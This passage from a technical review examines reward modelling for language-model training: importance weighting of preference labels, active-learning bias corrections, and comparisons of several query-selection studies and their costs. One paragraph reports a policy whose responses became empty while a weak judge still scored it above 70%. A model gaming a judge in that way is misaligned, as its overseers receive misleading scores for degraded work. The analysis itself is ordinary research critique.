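| OCRM, two stages | 71.4 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
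| OCRM, three stages | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

OCRM did best in every column. WPO beat DPO in three columns and lost to it in the other three, though this version of WPO lacked the adjustment for typical tokens. RLP did worse than ordinary RL in three of four settings. Only the first column averages multiple runs. Over its three runs, the standard deviation was 1.7 points for three-stage OCRM and 2.7 for ordinary RL. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, OCRM's win rate was 70.4% and ordinary RL's was 57.0%. The extra reward models increased training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

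However, these gains are weak evidence for importance weighting, because the weights in the language experiments were almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues combined a mixture weight with α = 0.9 and flattening with η = 0.001. By their formula, no pair can weigh more than 10^0.001, or about 1.002, and a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times rarer still weighs 0.90. They suggest that this flattening roughly amounts to a geometric mean over tokens, but that would require an η of about 0.009 for their 106-token chat responses.

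Besides reweighting the labels, OCRM changes the reference for the KL penalty and retrains the reward model at each stage. In a single run, ordinary RL won 59.6%, and the full method with three stages won 71.7%. Keeping the first reward model and changing only the KL reference raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. The rest could come from the weights or from switching to a freshly trained reward model with different mistakes. Raising η from 0.001 to 0.03, which makes the weights far less equal, produced no clear trend, with win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%. The experiments lack a control that retrains the reward model at each stage with all weights equal to 1.

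### Using weights to choose queries

If labels remain, a developer can choose where to collect them with the later weighting in mind. Let t(x) be the share of comparisons of kind x in the target, s(x) the standard deviation of their answers and g(x) the share of labels they receive. After weighting by t/g, the noise in n answers contributes

(1/n) Σ t(x)² · s(x)²/g(x)

to the variance of the estimated average answer. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum is at least [Σ t(x) · s(x)]², and it reaches this minimum when g(x) is proportional to t(x) · s(x). Ao, Chen and Simchi-Levi (2024), in *Prediction-Guided Active Experiments*, give the same rule for choosing whom to sample in an experiment, and extend it to cases where a predictor can stand in for some of the answers.

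Suppose people split evenly on 20% of target comparisons (s = 0.5) and 90:10 on the other 80% (s = 0.3). The best division gives 29% of labels to the first group and 71% to the second. To reach the same precision, a 20:80 division, which matches the target, would require only about 6% more labels, while a 90:10 division, which matches the old data, would require five times as many. In this case, matching the later behaviour matters much more than allowing for noise in the answers. Like EPIG, the rule still depends on someone choosing the right target comparisons.

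*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) presents a method that chooses the selection probabilities as examples arrive one at a time. For each example, the learner calculates a probability P, requests the label with that probability and gives any label it receives a weight of 1/P. A labelled example that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, which on average makes up for the nine similar examples that the learner skipped.

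P is the largest difference in loss, for any possible answer, between models that still fit the data well. In the earlier robot example, two reward models gave the walk a 95% and a 55% chance of being preferred to the crawl. If the loss is the distance between the prediction and the answer, P is 0.40 and the weight is 2.5. For the two similar walks, with predictions of 52% and 48%, P is 0.04 and the weight is 25. The learner still favors queries on which the models disagree, but the weights give rarely chosen queries their proper influence. As long as P never falls below a fixed minimum, the learner eventually finds the best model of the kind it can fit, even if none is perfect. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) simplifies the calculation by comparing the best model with the best one that would classify the new example differently.

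On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, Beygelzimer and colleagues matched ordinary training with less than a third of the labels. On five other datasets, a simpler version used between 40% and 82% of the labels and had similar error rates on most of them. These were classification tasks, and the weights correct only for how the learner selects examples from the incoming stream. To target a later policy, the learner would also have to multiply by the ratio p/q or draw the stream from that policy.

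### Bias from selective queries

Most query methods fit the reward model without any such correction. In the length model, if the pool has equal numbers of both kinds of comparison, the best slope is zero. But if 80% of the labels chosen using the acquisition score compare 200 with 300 words, the fitted slope is −0.57, and choosing more labels the same way will not change it. Weighting those comparisons by 0.625 and the others by 2.5 would bring the slope back to zero.

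Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for the usual case, in which the learner picks M items from a pool of N without repeating any. If it picks the m-th item with probability g, the weight is

1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1) · g) − 1].

When the learner labels 100 items from a pool of 1,000, the first item it picks gets a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely as average to be picked, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely. The weights approach 1 as the learner labels more of the pool, because a fully labelled pool has no selection bias to correct.

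The corrective weights improved linear regression but not neural networks. Networks with about 80,000 parameters, trained on images of digits, had slightly worse test loss and accuracy with the correction than without it. In tests on other images and network types, the correction made little difference or slightly worsened results. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two errors with opposite signs. A flexible network fits its training data too well, which makes its loss look too low, while active learning picks hard examples, which makes the loss look too high. Removing only the second error can leave a larger total error.

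They still recommend weights for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting to the training data is no longer a concern. This could help with the held-out accuracy problem described earlier, because weighting old held-out comparisons by the later policy's ratios would estimate the reward model's accuracy on later behaviour, if the held-out set contains enough of that behaviour.

### Weights cannot supply missing labels

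Importance weights are always defined for language models, because a model gives every possible response some probability above zero, but the labels may contain no example of what the later policy does. The bad response discussed earlier became about 6,900 times more common and eventually made up 69% of the policy's output. It would probably be missing from 2,000 comparisons, and then no weighting could reveal the error. If it appeared once, the new fit would depend almost entirely on that comparison.

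The effective sample size does not detect a missing response. All the responses in the data have the same ratio, 0.31, so the effective sample size equals the full sample size. It is better to check the average of the weights, which should be about 1. Here the average is 0.31 because 69% of later behaviour is absent from the data. The weights for selective queries have the same limitation, because they cannot remove the bias from items that the learner could never pick. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing a small share of queries at random so that every item has a chance of being picked.

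When the old and new data barely overlap, a different approach is to make the reward model represent them similarly. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train a network to distinguish labelled source responses from unlabelled target responses, and train the reward model's representation so that the network can't tell them apart. They bound the target error by the source error plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is defined even when the distributions don't overlap. For a reward model trained on English preferences, average accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese rose from 62.1% to 66.1%.

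Reweighting labels reuses existing preferences, so it cannot show whether people judge the new behaviour by different standards. When Wu and Choudhury moved from short arguments to full essays, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56, while training on labelled essays gave 0.86. They did not train policies on these rewards.

### Weights can fade in large networks

The other objection is that weights may stop mattering once a network fits all its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tried weight ratios up to 256 to 1 in either direction. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios the effect eventually disappeared. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect, and how much depended on the strength of the penalty.

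Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, trace this to the solutions that gradient descent favours when a model can separate its training data. Once a reward model ranks every labelled pair correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by widening all the predicted differences. If two pairs did not affect each other, weights of 8 and 0.22 would put their predicted differences about 3.6 (ln 36) apart, however long training continued. That gap is large when the predicted differences are 1 or 2, but negligible when they reach 100.

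This objection is less serious for reward models than for image classifiers, because developers often train reward models for only one pass through the data. But it still means that the benefit of reweighting depends on when training stops, which the consistency argument for OCRM does not account for. That argument also relies on the reward model being unable to fit the true reward everywhere, which will less often be the main problem with larger networks. One could test both points by training reward models of several sizes on the same old comparisons, with equal, flattened and full weights, and measuring their accuracy on fresh comparisons from the later policy as training continues.

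## What comparisons of query methods in language models found

Recent experiments with language models disagree about whether choosing queries helps. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that an active rule had no consistent advantage over random choice. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules and found some much better than random choice and others worse. Two other papers favour selection. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) selected prompts, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) selected responses for training a reward model.

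| Study | Model | Candidate pool | Judge | Labels | Baseline | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Four models, 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Current policy's responses | Three reward models and the GPT-5 family | About 10,000 | Random pairs | Win rate over the starting model; accuracy on seven benchmarks |
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma, 9 billion | 16 responses per prompt from the current policy | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Up to 200,000 | Offline training; online training with random pairs | Win rate over the starting model |
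| Melikidze and colleagues | Tulu 3, 8 billion | Responses from 30 other models | A large language model | Up to 60,000 | Random pairs and three other heuristics | Four tests of the policy; RewardBench 2 for the reward model |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion; Mistral, 7 billion | Prompts, each with several responses | Reward model with 8 billion parameters | Half of 60,000 or 33,000 prompts | Random prompts | Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard |
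| Cercola and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million | Current policy's responses | PairRM, a small preference model | 1,400 or 3,500 | Random pairs | Reward model's accuracy |

Models supplied the labels in all of these experiments, so the results may not carry over to human judges.

### Two rules for the current policy's responses

Oh and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues both drew their candidates from the current policy, but they scored them very differently.

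The rule that Oh and colleagues tested keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then selects, among the responses to those prompts, the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. Random choice had a higher average win rate than this rule in 17 of 27 combinations of task, model and judge. These included all six combinations with judges from the GPT-5 family, where random choice led by 3 to 19 percentage points. In the three of those six in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained to follow instructions, the rule's policies won only 49% to 52% of comparisons with the starting model, so they had hardly improved. Random choice led to win rates of 53% to 58%.

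The second step may be the cause. A large difference in implicit reward means the policy is already confident about the winner. If the difference is 3, the policy predicts that the higher-scoring response will win 95% of the time. When the judge agrees, the update is about a tenth as large as for an evenly matched pair, and when the judge disagrees, it is almost twice as large. The rule is therefore useful only if the policy is often confidently wrong. Oh and colleagues tested no other active rule, so their result doesn't show that every form of selection fails.

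Asghari and colleagues chose queries by disagreement, the score that gave mixed results with three reward models in 2017. Their ensemble has 100 small networks that all take the same language model's representation as input. Each network includes a fixed random component, which helps keep the networks from becoming alike. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, and the judge compares the pair with the most disagreement out of the 120 possible pairs.

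Their examples suggest that the rule helps by avoiding pairs of responses that say the same thing. Random choice will sometimes waste a label on such a pair. For a prompt asking whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing the two least similar responses would also avoid this waste, without estimating reward uncertainty, and would be a useful baseline.

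### Dividing the tenfold gain

Asghari and colleagues compared four versions of training:

- offline: collect all the labels on the starting model's responses, then fit the reward model and train the policy
- periodic: repeat the offline procedure after every 25,600 new labels, using the latest policy to generate responses
- online: update both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, with random pairs
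- information-directed: train as in the online version, but choose pairs by disagreement

Periodic and online training both improved on offline training. Neither closed the gap to the information-directed version, according to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt. The paper itself shows the results as curves and doesn't state how many labels each step saved, so we cannot divide the tenfold gain exactly among the steps.

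Online and offline training differ in more than the age of the behaviour that the judge sees. The online version trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, whereas the offline version uses random pairs. The online version also needs a separate reward model, since the best version without one was only somewhat better than offline training. Finally, it needs an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to every training signal. The usual signal is the predicted probability that a response beats its rival, minus one half, so the nudge slightly reinforces even an evenly matched response. Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed unless the learning rate was lower, which also limited the gains. At 20,000 labels, periodic training is still in its first period, so its results at that point are poor evidence of the value of recent behaviour.

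Comparing online with information-directed training isolates the effect of query choice better. The policy trains on a single reward estimate rather than directly on the ensemble, and the language model underneath stays frozen while the ensemble trains, so modelling uncertainty can help only by improving the choice of pairs. The information-directed version also has a larger network for its single estimate, but Asghari and colleagues found that such a network didn't help the other versions. However, the policy also trains directly on the queried pair, so choosing a pair changes the policy's training examples as well as the labels. Labelling the high-variance pairs but training the policy on random ones would separate these effects.

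Asghari and colleagues measured the tenfold gain, but they extrapolated a thousandfold gain at 1 million labels. For each method, they fitted the win rate after n labels with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants. Setting two such curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match n information-directed ones is proportional to n raised to the ratio of their values of b. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, this ratio must be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the gain at 1 million would be only about 230.

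The prediction also compares the method with offline training on 1 billion labels, 5,000 times as many as in the longest run. The formula assumes that win rates keep rising towards 100%, so it does not account for overoptimization. The same simulated judge both supplied the labels and measured the win rates. The tenfold gain is good evidence for the method under that judge, but the thousandfold gain is a guess about much larger budgets.

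### When the choice of responses matters more than the answers

Melikidze and colleagues used a much more varied pool of responses than the current policy provides. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families each wrote a response, and a rule selected two of the responses to compare. They used the resulting comparisons to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

Three of the rules come from research on dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly compares two options and sees only which one wins. Two of these are designed to compare good options as often as possible, while the third, InfoMax, picks the most uncertain comparison. Melikidze and colleagues also proposed two rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, designed to pick pairs with a large difference in quality. The table shows improvements over the starting model in points out of 100. Melikidze and colleagues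 treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and below 2 points for reward models as noise.

| Rule | Pair selected | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four and one of the others | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, always | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
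| InfoMax | Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Best response under each of two sampled rewards | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | Response with the best worst-case odds, and its hardest rival | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | Best under one sampled reward, worst under another | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible difference in quality | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

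All three dueling-bandit rules led to worse policies than random choice. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB identified good responses but often compared two strong ones, which gives DPO little to learn from. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons led to better policies than 60,000 random ones.

This seems to contradict optimal design, in which a lopsided comparison provides little information about the reward. But DPO also trains on the responses themselves, making the winner more likely and the loser less likely. DeltaQwen, which makes no queries and always treats the larger model's response as better, had the highest policy score. The policy scores therefore depend heavily on which responses DPO trains on, and they are weak evidence of how efficiently a rule learns preferences.

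DeltaQwen also had by far the worst reward model. InfoMax tied for the worst policy but had the fourth-best reward model. Across the nine rules, the rank correlation between reward model quality and policy quality is only about 0.18. The choice of policy test also matters, because AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than half of DRTS and DeltaUCB's lead over random choice.

The training algorithm also changes the ranking of query methods. With two alternatives to DPO, DeltaQwen did much worse, while random choice and double Thompson sampling did well when they had many labels. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best.

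Cercola and colleagues used a Laplace approximation to represent uncertainty in about 512 weights in the reward model's last layer. Their rule picks the best response under a sampled reward, then pairs it with a second response that is either strong or makes the outcome of the comparison hard to predict. A setting, α, controls the balance between these two goals. With 1,400 labels, the reward model's accuracy averaged 59.7% over three runs with the best of five settings, compared with 56.1% with random choice. With 3,500 labels, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9% in a single run. Every setting beat random choice, but the random baseline did slightly worse with more labels, so noise may account for some of the larger gain. The findings are also hard to interpret because reward-model results can be a poor guide to policies, and Cercola and colleagues did not test whether any of these reward models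 led to a better policy.

### Choosing prompts

Guo and colleagues select prompts by their preference variance. For each prompt, a model writes several responses, and a reward model predicts the probability that one response in each pair is preferred to the other. The preference variance is the variance of these probabilities, and it can't exceed 0.25. It is close to zero for a prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?", because the responses are all similar.

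The size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is provably at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance, so an eightfold drop in variance halves this bound. This justifies skipping prompts with very low variance, but a high bound does not guarantee a large gradient, and a large gradient may not improve the policy.

In four combinations of model and dataset, training on the highest-variance half of the prompts gave a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than training on a random half, with an average difference of 1.9 points. Selecting by variance also did better than selecting the prompts with the largest reward gap between any two responses.

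Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback, a public dataset, led to a higher length-corrected win rate than training on the whole dataset (34.3% compared with 32.5%). But the top 10% wasn't compared with a random 10%, so the result doesn't show how much the selection contributed. Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human, but UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model.

The variance is measured on the starting model's responses, so the method does not account for the later policy. A second theorem adds a term for how far the policy has moved, equal to six times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of response pairs. That distance is the largest change in the probability of any set of pairs. Once it exceeds about 4%, the term is larger than any possible preference variance, and the bound no longer distinguishes useful prompts from useless ones.

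### Why the results conflict

Oh and colleagues suggest that a pool drawn from the current policy is already so informative that random choice is hard to improve on. Chen, Wang and colleagues provide some support in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (2024). They used about 1,700 labels on a Llama-2 policy's own responses to train an evaluator, which then labelled roughly nine times as many pairs for DPO. With random queries, the trained model beat the starting model by over 1 percentage point on AlpacaEval 2 and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Choosing varied queries added another 0.3 to 0.6 points on MMLU. Random queries therefore gave most of the improvement, although it came from the whole training process and not only from using current responses.

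But a pool of current responses can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also used one and still benefited from choosing pairs. Oh and colleagues also suggest that strong pretrained models leave little to learn, but Asghari and colleagues saw the benefit in a model with 9 billion parameters, while Oh and colleagues' largest had 7 billion. The conflict more likely comes from the training methods. Oh and colleagues relied on DPO's implicit reward and about 10,000 labels, whereas Asghari and colleagues used a separate reward model with an uncertainty estimate, and their method's advantage over offline training grew with the number of labels.

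Changing the judge can also reverse a conclusion. In the harmlessness tests, the active rule had higher win rates for all three models when a safety reward model called Beaver was the judge, but lower ones for all three when GPT-5-mini was. A ruined policy can also have a high win rate under a weak judge. In one run with Beaver, the responses initially averaged 206 characters. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%.

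Such collapses make averages over three runs unreliable. For that model and judge, random choice reduced benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, while the active rule left it almost unchanged. These figures would fit one random run losing about 30 points while the other two lost almost nothing. Oh and colleagues suggest that the active rule may prevent collapse in fragile models. Their instruction-following results weaken this idea, because each rule had three settings with average losses of more than nine points.

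### Labels, generated responses and computation

A method that needs fewer labels can still cost more overall if it has to generate more responses. The table lists the two largest savings in labels alongside the number of responses each method has to generate. The second row assumes random choice generates only the two responses it needs.

| Comparison | Labels | Generated responses |
|---|---|---|
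| Information-directed against offline training (Asghari and colleagues) | 20,000 against 200,000 | About 640,000 against 800,000 |
| DRTS against random pairs (Melikidze and colleagues) | 10,000 against 60,000 | 300,000 against 120,000 |

Information-directed training generates about 32 responses per label, half for choosing queries and half for extra policy training, while offline training generates about four. So although information-directed training needs only a tenth as many labels, it generates only about 20% fewer responses in total. The uncertainty estimate adds less than 5% to the reward model's parameter count.

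DRTS needs a sixth of the labels but two and a half times as many responses, from models that may be much larger than the policy. This is a good trade when experts supply the labels, but a less attractive one when the judge is a cheap model. Melikidze and colleagues suggest choosing which models to query before generating the responses.

Selecting prompts by preference variance also requires computation that is easy to overlook. To select half of 60,000 prompts, one must generate several responses to all 60,000 and score them with an existing reward model. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, each cycle of querying and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random choice. The active rule did not consistently save any labels. The extra time could have been worthwhile if labels were expensive and the rule had saved many of them.

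### A fair test of anticipation

None of the five studies in the first table shows whether choosing queries for the later policy is better than choosing them for the current one. Four changed how the learner scored pairs, and Guo and colleagues changed how it selected prompts. PILAF tried to anticipate the next policy, but it also changed the generated responses.

A fair test would change only the target distribution and keep the candidate pool, judge, label budget, acquisition score and training procedure the same. One version could target the starting model's responses, another the current policy's, and a third a forecast of the later policy's. The pool would need responses typical of all three, or the different targets could lead to nearly the same queries. A separate judge should evaluate the final policies at the same KL divergence, over several runs of each version.

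A run with perfect foresight would also be useful. The designer would train a policy once, then start again with that trained policy as the target. If perfect foresight did not help, forecasts probably wouldn't either.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, ran a test of this kind in simulation. They choose pairs to minimize

tr(I_π · Σ⁻¹),

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the labelled pairs and I_π is the covariance of the response features under a target policy π. Up to a constant, this is the average variance of the estimated reward difference between two responses drawn from π. It is therefore a form of V-optimality that targets differences. Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the final DPO policy's loss that both depend on this quantity.

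In one version, π was the best policy under the true reward, which amounts to perfect foresight, and in another it was the reference policy. The simulations used fixed features, so nothing else in the criterion changed. The two versions had nearly identical losses, so anticipating the policy that training would produce added almost nothing. Both did better than choosing pairs uniformly or sampling them from the reference policy.

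But anticipating the trained policy was unnecessary in at least one of the two simulations, because its rewards were nearly equal. That keeps the best policy close to the reference unless β is very small. The earlier example with common, uncommon and rare responses shows what can happen when the policy moves further. If all answers are equally noisy, targeting the reference policy spends about 70% of the labels comparing the common response with the uncommon one. Targeting the tilted policy at β = 0.25 spends about 63% comparing the uncommon response with the rare one. To estimate the rewards equally well for the tilted policy, the plan that targets the reference needs more than twice as many labels. At β = 0.5, it needs only about a third more.

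Han and colleagues also tried their method on language models. With 175 labels on film reviews, it gave GPT-2-large a better balance of reward and KL divergence than arbitrary pairs did. In Anthropic's dialogue data, using the method to select 80,400 or 96,480 of 160,800 pairs led to higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4.1, than choosing the same number arbitrarily. These tests compared the method only with arbitrary pairs, so they don't show whether the target matters. The dialogue data would suit a fair test because the pool and its human labels already exist. A researcher would only have to recompute I_π from a trained policy's responses, select pairs again and repeat the training.
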